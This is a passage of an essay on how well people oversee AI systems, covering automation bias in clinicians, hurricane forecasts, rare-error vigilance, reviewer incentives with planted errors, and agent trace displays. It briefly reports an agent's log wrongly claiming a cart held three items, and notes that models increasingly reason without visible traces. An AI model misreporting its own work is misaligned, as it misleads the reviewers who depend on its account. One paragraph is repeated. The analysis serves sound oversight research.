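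These physicians rejected more bad advice than the headline figure suggests. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and in 76.1% when some recommendations contained errors. If the whole loss fell on the three cases with altered recommendations, they were still right in about 62% of those. Not all of these correct diagnoses came from detecting errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and the rest never saw the bad advice.

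An older experiment found far less resistance to wrong suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%.

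In both experiments, the share of final answers that were correct when the advice was wrong gives a rough estimate of the error model's detection rate, q. The share that were wrong when the advice was right gives a rough estimate of the false correction rate, f. Accepting all of the advice would have been better if its error rate was below the break-even rate, f/(q + f).

| Who decided | q | f | Break-even model error rate |
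|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |
| AI-trained physicians | about 62% | 9.5% | about 13% |

Applying the JAMA essay's arithmetic to these measured rates, a model that errs in 5% of cases would be more accurate alone than with any of the four groups. The main reason is f, the rate at which experts err when the model is right, which was nearly 10% for the physicians. If a model errs in 10% of cases, a group with that rate would have to correct about 86% of the model's errors to match the model alone, and correcting all of them would lower the error rate only to about 8.6%.

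The table probably understates how well the experts would do in practice. Radiologists often disagree by one category about the same mammogram, so some of their false corrections may be ordinary differences of opinion with little effect on the patient. The figures also count all errors equally. If a missed disease does ten times the harm of a false correction, the break-even rate for the physicians falls from about 13% to about 1.5%. On the other hand, the advice was wrong in 30% of the radiologists' test cases and half of the physicians' altered set, much more often than a good model would be, and frequent errors give people a reason to stay alert.

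A study that counts every error shared by an expert and an AI as automation bias will exaggerate that bias, because experts sometimes make the same error without seeing the AI's advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but showed its suggestions in only about half. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Physicians who could not see it did so 38.8% of the time, because the case misled them too. The difference was not statistically significant, and the company that makes the assistant took part in the study.

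AI can also mislead experts by missing something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British screening radiologists read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and had an artificially high number of errors, but unlike the two in the table, it measured how the readers performed without AI. The source of the advice may not matter much. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice misled physicians to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

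Evidence from real consultations is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This suggests that physicians did little copying, but the comparison would not detect cases where a physician missed a chatbot's error by not looking into it.

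### Warnings from other models

If physicians follow bad advice because they can't tell it from good advice, a signal that separates the two should help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families. The physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

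The model, the training and the number of errors were the same in both groups, so the gain came from the benchmark figure, the traffic light or both. Among the experiments with physicians, this is the clearest evidence that oversight structure can change the quality of the final answer. However, the interval is wide, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two signals. The overall score also doesn't show whether the signals helped physicians to reject bad advice or gave them the confidence to accept good advice.

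The traffic light may work less well on errors a model makes on its own. The researchers invented the planted errors, so the three other models had no particular tendency to share them. When a misleading case or misleading published literature leads ChatGPT into an error, the other models may make the same one, and then the light will be green despite the error.

The researchers made up the planted errors, so the three other models had no particular tendency to share them. When ChatGPT makes an error of its own because a case or the published literature is misleading, the other models may make the same error, and the light will then be green despite the error.

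### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting is a rare operational case in which experts and an AI model predict the same events and anyone can score the predictions afterwards. The US National Hurricane Center publishes official forecasts of each storm's track (its path) and intensity. Its forecasters compare many computer models before making their own forecast. According to the National Weather Service, they began using the new AI weather models as guidance in the 2025 season, and Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that Google DeepMind's model was among them. The official forecast therefore comes from experts with AI, while DeepMind's own forecast is close to AI alone.

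In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared DeepMind's model with the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. DeepMind's model predicted tracks better, by as much as 30% at five days, and predicted intensity about as well. Lowry's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (Local 10, 2026) reported that DeepMind had also ranked first in the 2025 Atlantic season, with the official forecast second.

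One season is a small sample, and a single difficult storm can shift the averages. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tropical storms and 5 hurricanes in the 2025 Atlantic season. For Hurricane Melissa that year, NOAA rated DeepMind's track forecasts as comparable to the official ones or slightly better. But a lead that lasts into a second season is hard to attribute to luck. By the summer of 2026, forecasters had good reason to expect DeepMind's tracks to beat their own, which answers the objection that nobody knows beforehand whether the expert or the AI will be better.

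The Center's forecasters still make the final decision on the official forecast (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026), partly because they aim for consistency as well as a small average error. A model's predicted storm track can shift back and forth every six hours, and officials deciding on an evacuation can't follow each shift. The forecasters therefore adjust gradually, knowingly giving up some accuracy. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts shifted back and forth before settling on an eastward shift. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who compiled the comparison, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

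Lowry does not estimate how much of the 30% this caution explains. If forecasters added only steadiness, a program that averaged DeepMind's successive runs might provide it more cheaply.

Forecasters also need to know which model to trust for each kind of forecast. The European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks very well in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were no better than a simple statistical baseline because it weakened storms too quickly. Anyone who trusted its intensity forecasts because its tracks were good would have underestimated dangerous storms. The best intensity forecasts so far in 2026 came from an automatic procedure that blends several models and corrects their known biases. It did better than both DeepMind and the Center's staff. Combining models this way improves forecasts without depending on a person to review each one.

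### Advice is not the same as review

Those who put structure first can object, largely correctly, that most of these studies test advice to a decision-maker rather than a designed review process. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only 3 of the 106 experiments divided the task between the human and the AI in advance. Their average effect size (g) was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a considerable loss or a large gain. About 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, whereas an agent usually produces something open-ended, such as an analysis or a program.

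The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial wrote their own answers and could consult a chatbot. The trial didn't test giving them GPT-4's finished answer, telling them where it tended to fail and asking them to change only what they could show to be wrong. The biologist who checks a list of excluded wells has a narrower job, and she can look at the raw curves. Narrowing the job in this way should reduce f most, and f is where the advice experiments had their worst results.

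The studies are evidence against much current oversight, in which a physician uses a chatbot and has the final say, though they don't show that human review must make a strong model worse. Goh and colleagues note that many health systems already offer their staff such chatbots, often with little or no training. An organisation that relies on this arrangement to catch errors can't dismiss the evidence by arguing that a better design would have done better.

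The reply is weaker against the hurricane forecasts, because the Center's forecasters work carefully. They are specialists who know their models' biases and check their own results every season, but their track forecasts are still less accurate than the best model's. Their process does have aims other than track accuracy.

Advocates of structured review have also not yet shown that a well-designed review beats a stronger model working alone. The traffic lights improved physicians' scores, and independent first judgements did better than advice in *Beyond AI advice*, but neither finding shows this. The cardiology trial might have shown it if it had included a third set of assessments, from AMIE alone. The specialists could then have counted the errors that the cardiologists removed and the ones they added.

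## Attention when errors are rare

In the trials by Qazi's group, the physicians who received faulty AI advice encountered a deliberate error in half of their cases. A good model errs far less often, and a reviewer may go a day without finding a mistake. Reviewers then tend to catch a smaller share of the errors that do occur, partly because people overlook what they seldom see and partly because careful checking takes effort and rarely finds anything.

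### The same cancers in two settings

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. Prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target, such as a tumour or a weapon. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a test of whether the effect occurs in experts' ordinary work. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the screening queue of an urban hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms in the queue showed cancer. Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience read the queue, and none reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 inserted cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where prevalence was 50%.

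In the clinic, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Most of the misses can't have been due to invisible tumours, because all six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), though that difference could be due to chance.

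The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have reduced their motivation rather than improved their accuracy. That argument does not address interruptions or a long queue, which could also make a radiologist miss more cancers in the clinic. A cleaner experiment is hardly possible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer, and a laboratory version at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal images.

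### Sensitivity and threshold

A reviewer may miss more errors because she has become worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or because she now wants more evidence before she objects. Signal detection theory, the standard framework for such judgements, measures the two separately. If H is the share of targets that a person reports and F is the share of target-free cases in which she reports one anyway, then

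d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Sensitivity, d′, is higher when she separates targets from everything else more cleanly. The threshold, c, is higher when she is more reluctant to report a target at all.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images at low and at medium prevalence. People's threshold for reporting a target was much higher when targets were rare (g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46, where negative values mean a higher threshold at low prevalence). Sensitivity did not reliably change (g = 0.13, −0.11 to 0.37). Professionals' thresholds shifted about as much as novices' did. The true shift is probably smaller than this average, because the smaller studies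 reported larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

The mammography figures fit this pattern less neatly. They give a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, which Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, read as a sign that sensitivity fell too. But the figures are based on only 50 cancers and the difference in false alarms is uncertain, so they can't establish whether sensitivity fell.

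A higher threshold is sometimes the better choice. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 changes every output she objects to, always fixing the wrong ones and spoiling the correct ones. With a neutral threshold, she catches 84% of wrong outputs and spoils 16% of correct ones. If she raises the threshold until she catches only 50%, she spoils just 2.3%. When the model errs 5% of the time, the higher threshold leaves 4.7% of outputs wrong, compared with 15.9% for the neutral one. If all mistakes are equally harmful, she is therefore right to object less readily as errors become rare. But if a missed error does ten times the harm of a false correction, the neutral threshold does about 15% less harm. Evans and colleagues make the same point about screening, noting that doubting rare events such as flying saucers is usually wise, but that the same habit may be bad in someone looking for cancer.

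Feedback makes the shift larger. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, people who were told after every case whether they were right became more reluctant to report a target than people who got no feedback. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Many real reviewers learn only much later, or never, whether an output they approved was wrong, so experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the shift in these reviewers.

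### From images to text and code

These experiments are all visual searches, so applying their results to AI-written text or code is an inference. A radiologist knows roughly what a tumour looks like, but someone checking an agent's analysis may have to notice an unstated assumption or a missing step, and may have to redo part of the work to see it. Rarity probably lowers the detection rate for these errors too, since the threshold shift appears with very different kinds of images, but the search experiments can't show by how much.

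Rarity could also have the opposite effect. When people sort items one at a time along a continuum and get no feedback, they tend to widen a category as its clear examples disappear. An editor who no longer sees false statements in AI drafts might begin to treat clumsy sentences as errors. Her detection rate, q, would not fall, but her false correction rate, f, would rise. Caruso and colleagues describe this effect in classification tasks, but it doesn't reliably appear in visual search. Reviewing a report involves both searching and classifying, so either result is possible.

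### The price of vigilance

The low-prevalence effect can make even a reviewer who tries equally hard on every output miss errors. But reviewers can also choose to try less. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the resulting problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as an AI system becomes more reliable. A firm may then have good reason to postpone the better system, drop human oversight and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff engaged. It may do so even if the better system and an attentive reviewer would together produce the best work.

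The theorem by Yin and colleagues on accuracy-based pay generalises the paradox. In the simplest version of their model, a reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. She catches a share q(e) = e of the model's errors, at a cost to herself of e²/2. Her employer pays her R for every output that is correct in the end. Since an output is correct with probability 1 − p + pe, her expected gain per output is

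R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2

Extra effort earns the reviewer Rp per unit and costs her e per unit, so she increases her effort until e = Rp. To keep her effort at 0.5, the employer must set R at 0.5/p, which is 5 per correct output when the model errs 10% of the time and 50 when it errs 1% of the time. At the 1% error rate, the employer pays about 49.75 per output for effort that costs the reviewer 0.125. Nearly all of that pay is for outputs the model got right without her.

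The theorem applies beyond these particular functions. If each additional unit of effort is harder than the last and catches fewer errors, and reviewers care about expected pay, then any pay that is linear in the number of correct outputs must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. Random spot checks don't help, because most of the outputs the employer checks would have been correct anyway. For more complicated rules based on accuracy, such as a bonus for a high overall score, the lower bound on pay that Yin and colleagues prove grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. That bound only doubles when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, so a contract of this kind might cost much less than a linear one.

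An experiment with 180 people gives some evidence that pay affects how much they rely on AI. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from the observation that a rational person accepts AI advice when

P(AI correct) ≥ P(human correct) − λ/(γ + β)

where λ is the cost of solving the task herself, γ the reward for a correct answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. If she would be right 95% of the time, the AI is right 92% of the time and her effort costs 4% of what is at stake, she accepts the advice although she is the better judge.

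In one experiment, participants classified 30 distorted photographs with AI advice. Some received six pence for each correct answer, and others received three pence plus a bonus if they reached the correct answer on their own. Offering the bonus on every photograph encouraged people to pursue it at the expense of accuracy. A larger bonus, offered only where the AI's confidence was low, reduced overreliance and improved the final answers. However, errors were not rare in this experiment, as the researchers had chosen a third of the photographs because people did better on them than the AI. The targeted bonus also works only if the AI's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong.

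### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant wrong outputs in a share ρ of the reviewer's tasks, all with known answers, and pay her a bonus b for each planted error she corrects. Her expected gain is then ρbe − e²/2, so she chooses e = ρb. If 5% of tasks contain planted errors and the bonus is 10, her effort stays at 0.5 whatever p is. The bonuses cost the employer an average of 0.25 per output, compared with 49.75 for the flat reward when the model errs 1% of the time. The employer must still pay a basic wage and the cost of preparing the errors.

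Planting errors also increases the share of wrong outputs the reviewer sees. If the model errs 1% of the time, about 6% of the outputs she reviews are now wrong, which should counteract the low-prevalence effect.

Planting errors works only if reviewers cannot recognise them without checking the output. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering a correct output or reusing real errors that someone has already caught. Altered outputs are easy to produce in quantity but may not resemble the model's natural mistakes. Real errors do, but an organisation whose model rarely fails will have few of them, and its collection will leave out the kinds that nobody noticed.

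The model also assumes that effort never turns a correct output into a wrong one, so f is zero. Real reviewers make false corrections, and a bonus for planted errors alone may encourage them. On a yes-or-no task, a reviewer could earn every bonus by reversing every answer the AI gives. To prevent this, an employer would have to include outputs known to be correct and deduct pay when the reviewer changes one to a wrong answer. Yin and colleagues report that their method cuts the cost of labelling data by 70% to 80%, but that figure comes from simulations in which reviewers respond to pay exactly as the model assumes.

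### Planted errors in experiments

Experiments with people show that planting targets can help, but only if they are the right kind. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays containing a T into 250 ordinary ones, and pointed out the T after each extra display, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no more false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, T and O, planting raised the share found from 68.7% to 74.4%. Planting helped even when the students got no feedback, so much of the benefit seems to come from expecting more targets.

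The benefit did not carry over to other targets. When every planted display contained a T, students became no better at finding an O, and vice versa. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had met most often in the planted displays, which may explain the result. If reviewers of AI reports behave similarly, planting wrong numbers would help them find wrong numbers but not missing caveats. An organisation would then need to plant every kind of error it wants caught, which it can't do for kinds it hasn't thought of. Becker and colleagues see this as an obstacle in baggage screening, where threats vary widely, though they leave open whether varied examples of weapons might help people find weapons in general.

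The study also used many planted displays. They made up a sixth of the total and raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. If they made up only 5% of the total, they might not improve perception as much, even if they were enough as an incentive.

Chen and Howe asked whether planted targets make better use of people's time than a second reader. In their version of double screening, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, one person searched each image, and the time saved went to images with planted targets, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. The searchers knew about the planting and received feedback on the planted images.

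When the targets were letters, planting probably raised the share found, but it was unclear whether it improved sensitivity. When the targets were fuzzy discs that resembled tumours, people again seemed to find more of them, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity stayed about the same. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial. Most of their participants were students without training in mammography. The comparison also wasn't quite even, because in the planted condition two reviewers in turn could confirm a suspected target, and confirmation from either was enough. That rule by itself would increase both hits and false alarms.

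The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Becker and colleagues compared planting with no planting, while Chen and Howe compared it with a second reader. Becker's students also searched for letters that they could hardly mistake once they had looked at them, whereas a fuzzy disc can be hard to tell from the background. Encouraging people to report more targets therefore adds few false alarms with letters but many with fuzzy discs. By analogy, planting may work better for errors that a reviewer can prove, such as a figure that contradicts its source, than for doubtful interpretations.

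Airports already plant targets on a large scale through threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners immediately when they have found one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that had not. Because the system's performance data are classified, outsiders can't easily judge how much of that improvement comes from attention and how much from training.

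### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper by Dell'Acqua that circulated in 2022, reports the experiment people most often cite for the claim that better AI makes people careless. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested everyone's mathematics, so each had a correct answer. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations from a purpose-built prediction algorithm, not a language model. Depending on the group, the algorithm was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. The instructions stated how accurate it was, and recruiters earned up to $20 extra for accuracy.

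Recruiters with the 75% algorithm spent more time on each application than those with the 85% algorithm and followed its advice less often. They were also more accurate on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The difference was not statistically significant when decisions were scored only as right or wrong. Most of the weaker algorithm's advantage came from more experienced recruiters.

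Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the regression results that recruiters were right about 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the weaker algorithm and 74% with the stronger one. Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with the better AI decided worse than those with none, but by Collins's figures they did slightly better. The stronger algorithm alone would have been right 85% of the time, so the recruiters who used it must have overturned at least an eighth of its correct recommendations, and more if they caught any of its errors. They may have been less attentive, but they would have been more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation. Collins suggests taking people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

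He also doubts that the headline result would replicate. The p-value was close to the conventional significance threshold, and the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. They described the stronger algorithm as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some". This wording may have changed the recruiters' behaviour as much as the algorithm's quality did. Dell'Acqua's evidence that recruiters worked less with the stronger algorithm is more convincing than his evidence that they made worse decisions.

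### When the better model still wins

Inattention does not necessarily cancel the benefit of a better AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, August 2026) models a worker who divides her time among projects. Each project takes a fixed time to set up, and she then decides how long to check the AI's attempt. If she knows how good the AI is, a better AI never reduces the number of projects she completes successfully. The number can fall only if she overrates the AI by more than a certain factor.

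Suppose set-up takes 9 units of time and one unit of checking catches 63% of errors, with diminishing returns after that. Without AI, she does best in this model by spending about 2.5 further units on each project, and 8% of her projects fail. With an AI that succeeds 90% of the time, she does best not to check at all. She completes 25% more successful projects than without AI, although the share that fails rises to 10%. If the AI succeeds only 60% of the time but she believes it succeeds 90% of the time, she also skips the check. Then 40% of her projects fail, and she completes about 16% fewer successful ones than she would without AI.

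So accurate beliefs protect the amount of good work, but the share of work that is good can still fall. A software firm that wants more working features may accept this. A hospital usually can't, because an extra correct diagnosis for one patient doesn't make up for a wrong diagnosis for another.

For the share of wrong outputs, the condition is simple if false corrections are negligible. Let the old model have error rate p₁ and its reviewer detection rate q₁, and let the new pair have p₂ and q₂. The better model leaves fewer errors when

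p₂/p₁ < (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₂)

The better model reduces the errors that get past review only if its error rate falls by a larger factor than the reviewer's miss rate rises. Even a reviewer who misses every error lets through only p₂, so the better model is certain to reduce them once p₂ is below p₁(1 − q₁), the share of outputs that were wrong and got past the old review. If a model errs 5% of the time and its reviewer catches 60% of the errors, 2% of outputs are still wrong after review. Any model with an error rate below 2% improves on that, even if the reviewer approves everything unread.

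In the mammography experiment, the miss rate rose from 12% to 30% as cancers became fifty times rarer. If the miss rate of a model's reviewer rose that much, the model would have to cut its errors by more than 60% for fewer of them to get past the reviewer. Although radiologists missed a larger share of the rarer cancers, they would miss only about 3 per 1,000 cases in the clinic, compared with 60 per 1,000 in the laboratory.

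When improvements are smaller, the outcome can depend on how the employer pays the reviewer. The next table compares the earlier incentive model, with a flat reward of 5 per correct output, to planted errors that hold detection at 50%.

| Model error rate | Caught with flat reward | Still wrong with flat reward | Still wrong with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| 15% | 75% | 3.75% | 7.5% |
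| 10% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 25% | 3.75% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.95% | 0.5% |

Under the flat reward, lowering the model's error rate from 20% to 10% makes the final output worse. Below 10%, the output improves as the error rate falls, though the reviewer contributes less and less. With planted errors, the output improves whenever the model does.

False corrections strengthen the case for doing without an inattentive reviewer. If her detection rate falls from 60% to 30% while she still spoils 2% of correct outputs, the AI's error rate below which her review adds more errors than it removes rises from 3.2% to about 6.3%. If the threshold shift also makes her spoil fewer correct outputs, that figure rises less or may even fall.

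A model that makes fewer errors can still do more harm if the errors that reviewers miss are more serious. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 5% to 1% of outputs, but reviewers catch only 20% of the errors instead of 60%. The share of outputs with a missed error falls from 2% to 0.8%, so the new model does more harm only if its missed errors are on average more than 2.5 times as harmful as the old model's.

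## What reviewers are shown

Even an attentive reviewer can miss an error if she never sees the information that would reveal it. Observation is one of Passi and Singh's four conditions for oversight, and an organisation can improve it without changing the model or the reviewer.

Suppose the biologist's agent has mistakenly discarded 11 wells with flat growth curves, nine of them treated with the compound, and reports that the compound slows growth by 8%. If she gets only the bare result, she has to redo the analysis to find the mistake. The full trace contains the command that dropped the wells, perhaps on line 340 of 900. A summary might read "cleaned the data, fitted growth curves and compared the groups", which is true but doesn't mention that wells were dropped. Cited evidence would link the 8% to the curves behind it, which would all look sound because the discarded ones are not included.

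She might instead get a list of requirements and assumptions that includes the line "Assumed that flat curves were sensor faults; excluded 11 wells." People have particular trouble noticing omissions, and this line states the omission so that she can object to it. But the line will appear only if the person or model writing the list recognises the exclusion as an assumption.

### Traces and checklists

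In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) compared ways of showing reviewers an agent's work. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Their agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser, and its standard trace contains the plan, a description of every action, periodic summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and checked its work as they saw fit. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In the most common error, which occurred six times, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer.

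Sometimes the trace itself was wrong. One participant added two side dishes to a pizza order and read in the log that all three items were in the cart, but the cart held only two.

Reading everything is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words or about half an hour's reading, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. People who diagnosed reasoning traces for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described them as too long and repetitive. Some judged the initial plan, some looked for key assumptions, and some watched for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. If these differences lead two people to miss different errors in the same trace, a second reviewer would be more useful.

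For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written justification with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what a correct answer required, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants reviewed finished runs and judged whether the answers were correct. They recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written justification and 65% with the checklist.

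The checklist also took longest, at about nine minutes per wrong answer compared with five for the citations. Each display was tested on different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to errors that were easier to catch. The participants' comments are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and the flowchart showed mostly process. An agent can follow a reasonable process, such as opening the right page on the right website, and still copy the wrong price.

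The third study compared the standard trace with a new display that added a checklist, highlights and links between them. Each participant used each display to judge four answers, two of which were wrong. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published imply the following counts.

| | Standard trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
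| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found errors faster with the new display than with the standard trace (g = −0.65), but their overall accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). The small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their judgement with the new display (g = 0.85).

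The checklist may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green tick beside it. A checklist built this way can expose an assumption the agent made openly, but it repeats any mistake the agent made about its own work.

Twelve people are enough to show that a failure happens and to suggest why, but too few to tell a modest improvement from none. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could make judgements moderately worse or much better. The interval for speed also includes zero (−1.54 to 0.12). The interval for confidence barely excludes it (0.01 to 1.88), and was calculated as if the 22 judgements were independent, although at most 12 people made them. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 in a comparison like this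 one would take roughly 200 people. Many participants also redid the task in their own browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a clearer benefit. People answered multiple-choice questions about ten runs of a coding agent, and they were faster and more accurate with a redesigned trace than with the agent's own logs. For some questions, however, they had to locate an error, so they already knew there was one. A reviewer at work usually has to decide first whether anything is wrong.

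A display can also show reviewers what changed without showing why. In an early version of the tool described in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), reviewers could see which cells an agent had altered at each step, but they found this insufficient because it didn't show the logic behind the changes. One reviewer wanted to know why the agent had chosen one option over the others available.

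### Explanations and acceptance

An explanation can help a reviewer find an error or persuade her that there isn't one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong. The study used five displays, with 25 people assigned to each.

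| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 40% |
| Full reasoning trace | 46% | 25% |
| Summary of the trace | 49% | 34% |
| Argument for the answer | 42% | 26% |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this conclusion better for the one-sided argument than for traces. Compared with the bare answer, the full trace made people reject fewer correct answers and left their rejection of wrong ones unchanged, so it helped them tell correct answers from wrong ones. Only the two-sided argument did noticeably better on both counts, but its seven-point advantage on wrong answers could be chance, because each percentage is based on about a hundred judgements.

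The trace could still mislead participants. When they said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers, but only 56% of their judgements were correct. Reviewers' sense of what helps them is therefore a poor guide for organisations choosing a display.

In this experiment and in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, the richer display reduced false rejections more than missed errors. When the model is accurate, a display that stops reviewers from rejecting sound work may improve the final output even if it doesn't help them find mistakes. This benefit is smaller if reviewers investigate before they change anything, because many false rejections then only waste time.

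Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found that a simple format can also help people locate errors. Fifty people judged short solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and some of the solutions contained one planted error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the sound solutions. When a plan preceded the steps, they located 57.1% and raised false alarms on 19.2%. Yet more participants preferred the plan-first format than any other.

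Each of those percentages comes from only about two dozen judgements, and the solutions averaged fewer than four steps, so the format may not work for much longer ones. The format also requires the model to write down its reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In those cases, a reviewer can see the answer and the agent's actions but not the thinking that connects them.

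### Explanation formats in radiology

In the largest of these experiments with experts, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026). One group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

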